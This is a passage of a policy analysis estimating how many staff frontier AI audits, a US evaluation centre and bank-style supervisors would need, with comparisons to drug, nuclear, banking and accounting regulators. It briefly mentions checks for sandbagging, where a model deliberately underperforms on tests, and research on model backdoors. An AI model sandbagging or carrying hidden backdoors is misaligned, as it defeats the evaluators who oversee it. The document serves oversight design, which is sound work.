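| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the inner workings of key systems, safety documents, decision records, staff | One or more accredited organisations, possibly with specialist subcontractors | About $1 million or more |
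| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Several accredited auditors with subcontractors | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus facilities at short notice and tamper-evident logs | Independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor runs her own private tests for dangerous capabilities through the model's API, the interface that other software uses to send it requests. She also tries to get around the safeguards, reads the documents she has received and interviews a few key staff. At this level she can find an obvious failure, but she is unlikely to notice if the company's behaviour no longer matches its written procedures.

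Most of the extra work at AAL-2 goes into closing that gap. The auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described. They read release checklists and records of disputes that staff escalated to management, then ask people in several departments how decisions really get made. They check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test, and compare statistical signatures to confirm that customers are using the same model they tested. An auditor willing to believe the company could skip these checks, so the labour rises with the auditor's scepticism even when the company has done nothing wrong.

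Deeper audits also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor wrongly extends a correct finding about one component to the whole company. For example, a developer may have a well-guarded public chatbot and an internal tool with much broader permissions. It may protect its API carefully while leaving the stored model exposed to theft. Safeguards that work separately can fail when an engineer connects the model to other software. To rule out such errors, an auditor has to examine many systems, the computing hardware they run on and how the company makes decisions.

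Findings also go out of date. A result may no longer hold after a developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues would therefore match the timing of checks to the speed of change: a deep review of governance once or twice a year, extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the model's behaviour. The staffing formula then needs more than one number for "reviews a year". A company with one annual governance review, four major releases and two incidents would have seven reviews, of perhaps three different lengths.

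By AAL-3, the audit is much like supervision. The auditors follow training runs and releases as they happen, and account for the company's use of computing power to see whether it has trained anything in secret. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, destructive testing of hardware samples for tampering, and several teams that share no tools or assumptions. These teams duplicate each other's work so that an error or a bribe affecting one should not affect the others.

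When the paper appeared in January 2026, only AAL-1 was in use. The authors count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at that level. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets, and AAL-3 possibly in early 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of the 48 authors work at METR or Apollo Research, which could expect to win some of the auditing work. Robert Trager also co-wrote the paper containing the worksheet, so the two sets of estimates are not wholly independent.

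### From prices to people

Brundage and colleagues give dollar amounts and calendar time but hardly any team sizes. The dollar amounts can be roughly converted to person-months using IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year for one federal technical employee. At ten working months a year, one person-month costs about $35,000.

| Level | Person-months per audit or year | Staff for six companies, each audited every year |
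|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 9–17 | 5–10 |
| AAL-2 | 29 or more | 17 or more |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4, at $3–5 million a year | 86–143 | 51–86 |

The $3–5 million range is one reading of "several million dollars". These results probably overstate the staff each price would buy, because private specialists can cost more than civil servants and an auditor's fee also covers computing, insurance and subcontractors. If a private employee costs $700,000 a year in total, every figure in the table halves. On the other hand, the AAL-2 price is a minimum, and all the figures leave out the developer's own staff, who must answer questions, retrieve records and set up secure access.

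Full-time equivalents also don't show how many different people are needed. An audit may need a specialist in biological weapons for three weeks. Six such audits would take 18 weeks of the specialist's time, less than half a full-time post, but the lead auditor still has to find a specialist who is available at six particular times. For this reason Brundage and colleagues expect firms to combine subcontractors, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit.

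The Illinois audit doesn't fit any level neatly. Its auditor reads unredacted documents and assesses internal controls, which resembles the organisational half of AAL-2, but isn't required to test a model. If six developers qualified and each audit took between 9 and 29 person-months, the audits would occupy only about 5 to 17 people in total. That number would grow quickly if courts, customers or a later law expected auditors to verify claims at the depth of AAL-3, where the same conversion gives 9 to 14 full-time people per company. Embedding two evaluators at each developer would take far fewer people than that, though they might follow decisions as they happen in much the same way as AAL-3 auditors.

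The AAL-2 estimate of 29 person-months is close to the lower British figure of 33. The comparison is weak, because the AAL-2 estimate comes from dividing a guessed price by an assumed salary, while the British figure includes an institute's research. Even so, both are well below the middle of the worksheet's range, and only continuous auditing at AAL-3 or AAL-4 clearly overlaps with that range.

### The cost of a whole testing centre

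Adding up audits leaves out the staff who build the tests, monitor the field and explain the results to officials. IFP included them by estimating the cost of a whole institution, CAISI. It took the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given CAISI, sorted them into four groups, estimated the staff for each after talking to people at leading evaluation organisations, and compared the results with bodies such as UK AISI. It estimated that a "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million.

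The limited centre would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and hidden backdoors. It would meet outside groups twice a year and keep a small team on international standards. With $84 million, CAISI could test more widely and more often, work closely with intelligence agencies and help run a centre where companies share reports of AI-enabled attacks.

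At about $454,000 per employee, the full cost that IFP's multipliers imply, these budgets would pay for the following numbers of people:

$26 million ÷ $454,000 ≈ 57 people

$84 million ÷ $454,000 ≈ 185 people

The cost of each group of tasks shows where the larger centre's people would work.

| Work | Annual cost before overheads | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
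| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership, operations and other support | Remainder | About 36 |

The remainder is larger than IFP's own staffing ratio implies. With six to ten technical employees for every support employee, the 149 people in the four groups would need only 15 to 25 support staff. The whole centre would then have about 165 to 175 people and cost $74–79 million. IFP may have applied its ratio separately to several kinds of support team, and it says "up to" $84 million. A range of 165 to 185 people is safer than the single figure.

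The actual number could be much lower. If CAISI spent as large a share of its money on computing and grants as UK AISI seems to, it would employ about 105 to 110 people with $84 million and about 35 with $26 million. Using one salary for all staff also adds some error. IFP acknowledges that the figure is too high for administrative posts and too low for senior researchers, whom CAISI would have to pay more than the top of the general pay scale.

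On these figures, nearly twice as many people would develop tests and standards as would run evaluations and monitor the field. IFP treats much of the development work as temporary because it expects a finished set of tests to last for many years before it needs a major update. Engineers could then move to other work, including running the tests. UK AISI's experience with cyber tests suggests that tests need replacing sooner, since models have become too capable for them within months. If new tests are needed continually, the 70 posts would be permanent.

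Other assumptions lower the count. IFP expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help build tests involving weapons materials, but doesn't count their employees. It assigns few people to general capability tests because companies already do these well. It also calls its staffing for research on backdoors and resistance to attack conservative, saying these teams could grow much larger before extra people stopped being useful. These are open research problems, so a list of tasks can't be used to determine how many people they need.

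IFP's much larger comparison figure assumes that the United States spends the same share of its government budget on its evaluation centre, CAISI, as Britain spends on its own. CAISI would then receive $850 million a year, enough to pay for about 1,900 people at $454,000 each. But this figure depends on the size of the American budget, which does not affect how long a model takes to test.

The costing does not specify how many models CAISI would evaluate in a year, but the implied headcounts allow a rough estimate. The 39 people who monitor and run evaluations would have 390 person-months a year. If they did only audits at the worksheet's high-risk depth, they could complete seven at the low end of its range of effort per audit and less than one at the high end. At AAL-1 depth they could complete 23 to 45. The British rate includes building tests, so a fair comparison should also count the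 70 developers. Together, the two groups would have 1,090 person-months, enough to cover 16 to 33 models. All these figures are upper limits, because the same staff would also study foreign AI projects and write standards.

Even the equipped centre would be a research and testing body with no enforcement arm. IFP assumes that CAISI examines unreleased commercial models under agreements with their developers, so the budget includes no investigators to find out what a company has withheld and no lawyers to force the company to hand it over. The budget also includes no staff to license or inspect private auditors, so CAISI would need more than the 165 to 185 people to certify private assessors, as OpenAI's blueprint proposes.

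## Reviewers and inspectors of medicines, nuclear plants and banks

Regulators of medicines, nuclear plants and banks employ technical examiners as well as the investigators and lawyers that IFP left out of its testing centre. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) forms a team for each new drug application, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at each power plant, and the Federal Reserve assigns a permanent team to each of the largest banks. An AI regulator organised like the FDA would need more people whenever companies released more models, whereas one organised like the Federal Reserve would need another team only when another company reached the frontier.

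Stein and colleagues compared their estimate of hundreds of staff to nuclear safety and life sciences. Banking may be a closer match, because bank supervisors continuously examine a whole company, mostly through its records and people.

### A team for each medicine

When a company applies to sell a new drug, the FDA assigns physicians, statisticians, chemists, pharmacologists and toxicologists to review it, with a project manager to keep them on schedule. The physicians judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms, the statisticians check the company's analysis of its trials, and the chemists examine how the company makes the drug. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six. For a drug with a new active ingredient, these periods begin after a two-month check that the application is complete.

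The length of a review is a poor guide to the labour it takes, because reviewers work on several applications at once. Suppose, for illustration, that six specialists review one application over ten months and each spends a third of their time on it. The review takes 20 person-months. At that rate, reviews of the 24 AI models a year in the earlier invented example would need 48 people. If the six specialists did nothing else for the ten months, the reviews would need 144. An estimate that uses the FDA's team size without its time records could therefore be wrong by a factor of three.

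The FDA's deadlines are more useful to an AI regulator than its team sizes. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund reviewers, and in return the FDA has committed to review deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market and the company loses sales, so companies have a strong reason to want enough reviewers. OpenAI's blueprint for CAISI would not give AI developers this incentive.

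In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs and said that the cuts would not affect reviewers. But reviewers rely on support staff to schedule meetings with companies, maintain computer systems and handle legal questions, and they take on some of that work when support staff leave. In the staffing formula, cutting support staff can therefore raise the person-months per review even if the number of reviewers stays the same.

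A drug application is also easier to review than an AI model would be. The company has already run trials of a fixed product, often after discussing their design with the FDA, and the product stays the same after approval. AI models keep changing after release, and a developer could replace a model with a better one before a ten-month review was finished. An FDA-style team for AI would have to work much faster, with more people on each model at once.

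### Inspectors at each nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long posted at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They have offices at the plant, walk through it, watch maintenance and tests, and read the operator's records of faults. The United States has 54 plants, which means at least 108 resident inspectors. The same ratio would give six AI companies 12 resident inspectors, which matches the earlier example of two embedded evaluators per company.

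Twelve resident inspectors could not inspect six frontier developers by themselves. The NRC supports its own residents with specialists from regional offices, who visit to examine subjects such as fire protection, radiation and security, and with headquarters staff, who review safety analyses and decide on licences. Resident inspectors at AI developers would need similar support, including someone who could repeat a safety test when they noticed an odd result.

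In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its oversight of reactors to reduce unnecessary burdens, and to cut staff as part of a reorganisation. An established regulator's staffing ratio partly reflects political choices, and a later government can change it even if the risk stays the same.

Basing inspectors at a nuclear plant makes sense because so much of the danger is physical. In an essay on LessWrong, an online forum with many posts about AI risk, Michael Bennett argues that people who picture regulators based inside AI companies put too much weight on being on site. He thinks AI supervisors could do most of their work remotely, as many bank supervisors do, and visit the company's offices mainly to examine a model's inner workings, so that no copy of the model has to leave the building.

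### A team for each large bank

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes bank supervisors' work in unusual detail. The researchers all worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the regional arm of the central bank that oversees most of Wall Street, and used its internal records of staff hours for 2014. The New York Fed was responsible for 12 of the 16 firms in the Federal Reserve's programme for the most complex financial companies. Nine of the 12 were banks and three were other companies, including the insurer AIG.

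A senior supervisory officer leads each team and deals with the firm's chief executive and board, while a deputy manages the daily work. Financial analysts follow the firm's earnings, capital and access to cash. Business line specialists learn how each part of the firm makes money, and corporate function specialists study matters such as pay incentives and plans for surviving a crisis. Specialists in particular risks, such as loans to property developers or computer failures, also join the team from separate departments for long periods.

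| New York Fed staff on the most complex firms, 2014 | Total | Average per firm | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the firm's own team | 137 | 12 | 8 | 21 |
| Risk specialists working on the firm | 104 | 9 | 2 | 18 |

These are full-time equivalents based on hours that the staff reported themselves, so they contain some error. They total 241 people, or about 20 per firm. Bennett estimates 15 to 20 dedicated staff for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies in 2014. That is about right as an average if it includes the risk specialists, but too high for the teams alone. Staffing also varied widely between firms, and the largest team had 21 members, excluding risk specialists.

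A team spends most of its time on routine monitoring. Members receive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports from the firm, look for changes, and meet managers to ask about them. They often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can reveal a problem. When something looks wrong, or the team doesn't understand part of the business well enough, it examines that area in depth. A formal examination involves a letter to the firm, a memo setting out the questions, testing of individual transactions, written findings, a closing meeting and a report, with senior staff checking the work at each stage.

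Eisenbach and colleagues divided about 189 full-time equivalents of work on these firms into four categories. Routine monitoring, together with any work that didn't fit the other three, took 113, or 60%. Reviews of the same subject at several firms took 30, examinations of single firms took 25, and less formal investigations took 21.

If an AI team of 20 divided its time the same way, it would have about eight people for detailed work. At ten working months a year each, they could supply 80 person-months, enough for two evaluations at the lower British rate of 33 person-months per model, with 14 person-months left over. A company that released four models in a year would need 132 person-months for evaluations alone. A bank-style team could know the company very well and still depend on an institute such as CAISI to test the company's models.

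Supervisors have also come to spend less time at the firms they oversee. The New York Fed's firm teams spent about 90% of their hours on site in the decade before 2014 but about 55% in 2014, when the Fed was moving them back to its own offices. Remote access to the firms' internal systems had become easier, and managers wanted the teams to share information with each other and keep their independence.

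### Current numbers at the Federal Reserve and the OCC

The Federal Reserve still supervises its largest banks continuously. At the end of 2025, its top category contained eight American banks with combined assets of $16.7 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. They had 121 outstanding orders to correct deficiencies, an average of 15 per bank, and supervisors have to follow up each one. The Federal Reserve has not published a current count of the staff on each team alongside these figures, so the 2014 data remain the best basis for a ratio per firm.

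The Federal Reserve is cutting supervision posts at its Washington headquarters, which are separate from the New York teams. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, told staff that the supervision and regulation division would shrink from nearly 500 authorised posts to roughly 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, argued that the cuts would make supervisors slower and weaker in responding to risks, and that it had taken nearly a decade to build up their capacity, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). A new AI supervisor could face the same delay even if it were fully funded from the first day.

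The Federal Reserve also saves labour by relying more on other bank regulators' findings and by not repeating checks that a bank's internal auditors have done well. A new AI supervisor could save less labour this way, because no other agency has been examining the same companies for decades, and the supervisor would first have to find out whether a developer's internal auditors do good work.

A large bank usually has more than one supervisor. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervises banks with a national charter, including the main banks of several of the largest banking groups. It stations some of its examiners permanently at those banks. The OCC's 2025 annual report, reproduced in Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's Financial Statements* (2026), lists 3,138 employees, 66% of them examiners. That is about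 2,070 examiners for 1,010 institutions, or about two each.

An average of two is a poor guide to the staffing of a giant bank, because most of the 1,010 banks are small. In 2023 the OCC had 3,509 employees, of whom 63.8% were examiners, and it assigned 31% of its examiners to large banks, according to figures collected by ICBA (2023), a trade association for community banks. That comes to about 694 people. The OCC's totals don't show how many of them were resident at any one bank. Dividing them evenly among the 24 American banking groups with more than $100 billion in assets gives a very rough estimate of 29 each. The average could be higher, because the OCC doesn't supervise the main bank of every one of those groups, or lower, because its definition of a large bank may include smaller ones.

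The OCC is shrinking too. *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency*, in the US Treasury's budget for fiscal 2027, lists 3,482 full-time equivalents at the agency in fiscal 2025 and an estimated 2,767 in fiscal 2026, a fall of about a fifth. The 2025 figure is higher than the 3,138 employees in the annual report, probably because it measures work over the whole year, while the annual report counts staff at year-end. About 94% of the OCC's money comes from charges on the banks it supervises.

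The same budget gives a check on what a supervisor costs. Dividing the OCC's operating costs by its staff gives

$1,302 million ÷ 3,482 ≈ $374,000 per person in fiscal 2025

$1,204 million ÷ 2,767 ≈ $435,000 per person in fiscal 2026

IFP's figures for CAISI were about $350,000 before overheads and $454,000 with everything included, so its assumptions look reasonable for a supervisor as well as for a testing centre. The rise at the OCC probably reflects costs that fall more slowly than staff numbers.

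### The case for bank-style supervision of AI

Peter Wills argues for applying this model to AI in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). He says governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can meet the objective, where the objective matters more than the dangers of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

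In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for supervision because little is known about which risks will turn out to be serious. A detailed rule written today could miss next year's most important danger while forbidding something harmless, whereas supervisors can gather information first and decide later. Under his proposal, a law would forbid companies to do certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview employees and sit in on meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

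In a later essay, Bennett builds on this and asks how much attention each company should get. His answer is "dedicated continuous supervision", in which the same people concentrate on one company and gather information all year instead of waiting for an annual inspection or a product launch. He finds this arrangement only in finance and nuclear power, and tries to work out what those industries have in common.

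Part of Bennett's answer is that predictable checks are easy to game. A company that knows which report the regulator will read can make that report look good, but it can't prepare as easily for a supervisor who may ask for anything. Large banks and nuclear plants are also so complicated that an outsider needs months to understand one, and they can become dangerous between scheduled inspections. Bennett thinks all of this applies to AI. He particularly emphasizes models that companies use internally before any release, because checks tied to product launches could miss them altogether.

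Such close attention is expensive, so Bennett adds the conditions that an accident would do great damage and that there are few companies to watch. He counts three to six American companies at the frontier where catastrophic risks arise. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, counts five to ten firms that produce frontier systems, and Khan estimated roughly five. The number will grow if frontier capability becomes cheaper to reproduce, as older capabilities have. In that case, Bennett expects a tiered system, with full teams only for companies above some threshold.

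Bennett acknowledges that this method has a weakness, because finance and nuclear power may be closely supervised as a result of well-remembered disasters and the politics that followed, not because anyone calculated that this was the best arrangement. In the New York Fed study, Eisenbach and colleagues described what supervisors do but did not assess whether they do it efficiently or achieve their aims. The banking comparison shows that an AI supervisor of this kind could exist and roughly how large it might be, but it is much weaker evidence that 20 people per company would prevent a catastrophe.

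### From 45 to 120 supervisors, and who is missing

Bennett's figures imply a modest workforce of between 45 people (three companies with 15 supervisors each) and 120 (six companies with 20 each). At the OCC's cost per person, that would be about $17 million to $52 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff, so one government has already managed to recruit on this scale.

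The total changes a good deal with the count of companies and with the staff included.

| Staff per company | 3 companies | 6 companies | 10 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, as resident inspectors at a nuclear plant | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| 12, as in the average New York Fed team in 2014 | 36 | 72 | 120 |
| 15–20, Bennett's figure | 45–60 | 90–120 | 150–200 |
| 43, the New York Fed's teams with most of its shared staff | 129 | 258 | 430 |

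The figure of 43 people per firm comes from the New York Fed's department headcounts in 2014. Its whole supervision group had about 670 people, of whom around 150 worked in departments for smaller banks, foreign institutions and financial infrastructure such as payment systems. Dividing the remaining 515 or so among the 12 most complex firms gives 43 each. This overstates the support behind each team, because some of those people also worked on other banks. But it leaves out everyone in Washington and at the OCC.

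The people outside the teams are needed to compare firms, which a team that sees only its own firm can't do, and to analyse large data sets, write policy and run the organisation. About 40 of them were recruits in training programmes for examiners and risk specialists. An AI supervisor would need such a programme more than the New York Fed did, since hardly anyone has supervised an AI developer. Multiplying the number of companies by the number of team members leaves these trainees out.

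The range of 45 to 120 also omits the second agency. If a large bank has about 20 supervisors from the New York Fed and roughly 29 from the OCC, it has nearly 50 in total. At that rate, six AI companies would need almost 300. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the two figures come from different years and the OCC's is a rough average. Much of the overlap between the agencies exists for historical reasons, and a country designing AI supervision from scratch might prefer a single agency.

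The 120 supervisors would also not replace the people in the staffing formula who build tests, evaluate models or oversee private auditors, though they might reduce that work by sharing what they already know. A government that wanted both supervision and its own testing would need most of the 120 supervisors and most of the 185 people in IFP's testing centre, so choosing between the two groups on cost would be a mistake.

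Some differences between AI developers and banks would reduce the number of supervisors needed. OpenAI and Anthropic employ far fewer people than the largest banks and operate in fewer lines of business. A bank team follows lending, trading, payments and wealth management in dozens of countries, while an AI team interested only in catastrophic risk could ignore most of a developer's commercial work. Twelve good people might be enough for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's frontier AI work is part of a much larger business, so supervisors would need a clear definition of which parts they oversee.

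### Capture by the company

Close and lasting contact with one company makes regulatory capture more likely, in which officials come to serve the firms they regulate over the public. Bennett distinguishes a material form, in which an official goes easy on a company that might later hire her at a much higher salary, from a cultural form, in which she gradually adopts the company's worldview because she spends every day with its staff. Capture does more damage because supervisors have wide discretion, and their promise to keep the company's information confidential makes it hard for outsiders to see whether they have been too lenient.

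This problem may be worse in AI than in banking. Wills thinks the danger is especially great where companies can pay far more than the government, as AI developers can. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so the firms under supervision would also be among the most attractive future employers for everyone on the team.

Both authors answer that banking and nuclear regulators have long faced capture and have developed ways to limit it. These regulators move supervisors to another firm at least every five years and make them wait before taking a job at a company they supervised. They keep staff in their own offices, review the same subject at several firms at once, and bring in outsiders to check supervisors' conclusions. Some countries give two agencies overlapping responsibilities, so that a company would have to capture both.

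These safeguards are plausible, but they require extra staff, which a simple ratio of supervisors per company doesn't show. At the New York Fed, the senior officers supervising the most complex firms stayed in those posts for an average of only 2.3 years. If every supervisor moved that often and needed three months to learn a new company, the team would spend about 11% of its time learning. Moving every five years would reduce that to 5%. For a team of 120 supervisors, the lost time equals the work of six to 13 people. A long waiting period before taking an industry job could also deter applicants who would otherwise serve for two or three years. Overlapping agencies can nearly double the number of supervisors.

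Rotation works less well when there are few companies. A bank examiner can move among eight giant banks and dozens of other large ones, but an AI supervisor with only three companies to oversee would have seen them all after two moves. She would bring useful comparisons to the third company, but after that, the fresh perspective that rotation is meant to provide would have to come from new recruits.

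Companies can also keep secrets from supervisors without influencing them. A bank can require its traders to discuss business only on recorded channels, but two people can still talk in a corridor. The company produces most of the information that supervisors read, and there is far too much for 20 people to check in full. Bennett replies that every other form of regulation suffers more from this problem. An annual auditor, for example, sees less and has fewer chances to notice an inconsistency. He also expects companies to cooperate, since a suspicious supervisor can investigate further, which is much more expensive for them. His comparison with other forms of regulation seems right, but it gives no reason to think that a team of 20 would catch a company determined to deceive it.

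### No agreed measure of risk

Bank and nuclear supervisors can use numerical estimates of risk, but nobody has an equivalent number for the chance that an AI model will help to cause a catastrophe. A bank can calculate its value at risk, an estimate of the loss that its investments should exceed only rarely over a given period. A nuclear operator can estimate core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents a year that would damage the reactor's core. Both measures have known faults, and banks with respectable figures have failed, but they give the supervisor and the company a common starting point.

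Bennett replies that this strengthens the case for supervision, because a legislature can't write a sensible limit into law if nobody knows how to measure the risk. In that situation, officials who can change their questions as they learn are more useful than a fixed list of requirements. Wills similarly argues that a government that waits for the science to settle before hiring anyone will then have no staff who understand it.

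This is a good argument for choosing supervisors over rigid rules, but it doesn't show that bank staffing ratios would apply to AI. A bank examiner who finds that capital has fallen below the required level can point to the figure and demand a correction. An AI supervisor who thinks a developer's test for biological weapons risk was too easy would have to explain why, perhaps build a harder test, and answer objections from the company's experts. Each finding could take more work than a bank examiner's and be easier to dispute.

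Supervisors could start with the company's procedures while measures of catastrophic risk improve. The Federal Reserve leaves banks responsible for managing their own risk and concentrates on whether they do it well, examining the underlying data when it has doubts. Bennett suggests that AI supervisors likewise review internal risk management first, then try to repeat a safety test with a surprising result if something looks wrong. Even without an agreed measure of catastrophic risk, supervisors could check whether a company followed its own release procedure. They would still need evaluators to judge whether the procedure was strict enough, so the shortage of agreed measures means more technical staff to support each team.

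## Financial auditing: private auditors under a public overseer

Government officials examine banks, nuclear plants and drug companies. American law leaves the auditing of company accounts to private firms. The audited companies pay these firms, and a much smaller body inspects their work. Illinois will similarly require AI developers to hire auditors, but nobody will inspect the auditors' work.

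### From the accounts to the inspection report

A listed company prepares its own accounts. The audit committee of its board, made up of directors who don't manage the company, hires an outside firm to examine the accounts, and the company pays the fee. The auditors test samples of transactions, check that assets exist and look for weaknesses in the company's internal controls. The firm then signs an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture, and the company publishes it with the accounts.

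A firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before auditing a listed company. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It writes auditing standards, inspects the firms and can punish them. It is technically not a government body, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints its members and must approve its budget and standards.

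The PCAOB inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. Inspectors choose audits mainly because they look risky, choose a few others at random, and examine parts of each. The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to challenge the findings with the board. It then has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review the final report. By law, the PCAOB must publish a report on every inspection.

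An equivalent inspector for AI would review the auditor's files and might never deal with the developer. If an auditor had written that a developer followed its release procedure, the inspector would ask what evidence the auditor had seen before signing.

### How many auditors for each overseer

The PCAOB had 864 employees in December 2025 and expected to have 817 at the end of 2026, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. The "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit 3,108 companies that report to the SEC, or 51% of the total, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Aandeel big four op Amerikaanse controlemarkt stabiel* (2026), a Dutch summary of an annual market survey. The total is therefore about 6,100 companies, excluding shell companies that exist only to buy another business.

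The number of auditors depends on the average labour per audit, which is much harder to pin down. A small company's audit may take a few hundred hours, while a giant bank's could take 100,000 or more. If *a* is the average in person-years, the ratio is

overseers : auditors = 817 : (6,100 × *a*)

| Assumed average labour per audit | Auditors | Auditors per PCAOB employee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person-year | 6,100 | 7 |
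| 3 person-years | 18,300 | 22 |
| 10 person-years | 61,000 | 75 |

Private firms employ about 88% of the combined workforce even on the lowest assumption, and almost 99% on the highest. The table slightly overstates the PCAOB's share, because its staff also inspect foreign firms and the auditors of broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients. But it omits the SEC accountants who oversee the PCAOB.

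The design therefore moves most of the headcount from the state to private firms. The country still needs all of those auditors, plus the PCAOB's staff, and the companies pay for both. *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) puts the fees that fund the PCAOB at $306 million for 2026, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million. That averages about $46,000 per company, in addition to the audit fee.

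The work needed to check one audit can also be estimated from the PCAOB's staffing. The PCAOB reviewed more than 880 audits in 2025, including those of broker-dealers, and more than half of its personnel costs went to registration and inspections, according to Accounting Today. If half of its 864 employees did this work for ten months each, each review took about five person-months. Counting the whole staff gives about ten. These estimates include travel, management and the inspection of each firm's general procedures, so an inspector may spend far less time on a single file.

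### Cuts at the PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. That July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's chair, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members.

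The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026. In November 2026 the board approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still has to approve (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The 2026 budget is about $443,000 per employee, close to the cost of a bank examiner at the OCC or of IFP's imagined CAISI employee. At that rate, $350 million would pay for about 790 people.

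The number of enforcement actions that the SEC and the PCAOB together began against auditors also fell, from 58 in 2024 to 39 in 2025, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026). The PCAOB brought 84% of its actions that year before Williams resigned. The PCAOB's legal position is somewhat firmer, since a federal court in Washington ruled for it in September 2026 in a case arising from its disciplinary proceedings against two anonymous auditors (Plotnick, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*, 2026).

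The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans for inspectors to examine fewer individual audit files and look more at each firm's system of quality control, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. That could save inspectors time, but an inspector who only reads about a firm's procedures may not notice if its staff ignore them.

A similar body for AI would have a major advantage over CAISI if it could pay its staff as the PCAOB does. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, allows it to match private-sector pay, whereas a federal agency generally has to follow the government's pay scale. But the SEC, which must approve the PCAOB's budget, pressed for lower board pay, and the chair's salary fell from $672,676 to about $323,000 for 2026. The PCAOB's industry levy and separate legal form have given it secure funding but little protection from the officials who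 control its spending.

### Which AI audits could go to private firms

Brundage and colleagues propose private frontier auditors, some of them non-profits, under a "PCAOB-style" auditor of auditors. This overseer would be a non-profit that could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They argue that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies "grading their own homework", but that governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the checking themselves. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms, so they could do the same for safety auditors.

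This model appeals to the state because private firms can hire at market salaries and charge the developer. The state would only have to approve standards and supervise the overseer. That helps if the government can't recruit qualified people, but not if the whole country has too few of them, because the private firms would be trying to hire the same people.

Stein and colleagues would use private firms for only part of the work. They want a public body, or an auditor it appoints, to handle the most critical audits, and would let a company choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test procedure is standard. They then ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the job efficiently, which depends partly on the number of audits.

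This method assigns company audits to private firms. Bad accounts can ruin investors but rarely kill anyone, the information is less sensitive than a nuclear plant's security plans, and an auditor can check a balance without running long trials. Thousands of companies also need audits, far more than a public body could easily do itself.

Private firms can do AI governance and security audits because other industries have done similar work for years. They can also run simple model tests, which need only the access a customer has. Stein and colleagues want the state directly involved in the most sensitive model tests, since a successful test of whether a model can help with biological weapons produces information an attacker would want. Some security audits could reveal how to steal a model, so by the same reasoning the state would handle those too.

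This logic supports private auditing less strongly for frontier AI developers than for company accounts. The volume of work is one of the main reasons to use private firms for 6,100 sets of accounts, but the Illinois act may cover only about six developers. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few AI companies, a public body might be able to take a large role even if it were less efficient. Khan doubted the need for private assessors for the same reason. The remaining reasons to use private firms are pay, speed and existing expertise, and this case could weaken if a public body were allowed to pay competitive salaries.

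### The company pays its own auditor

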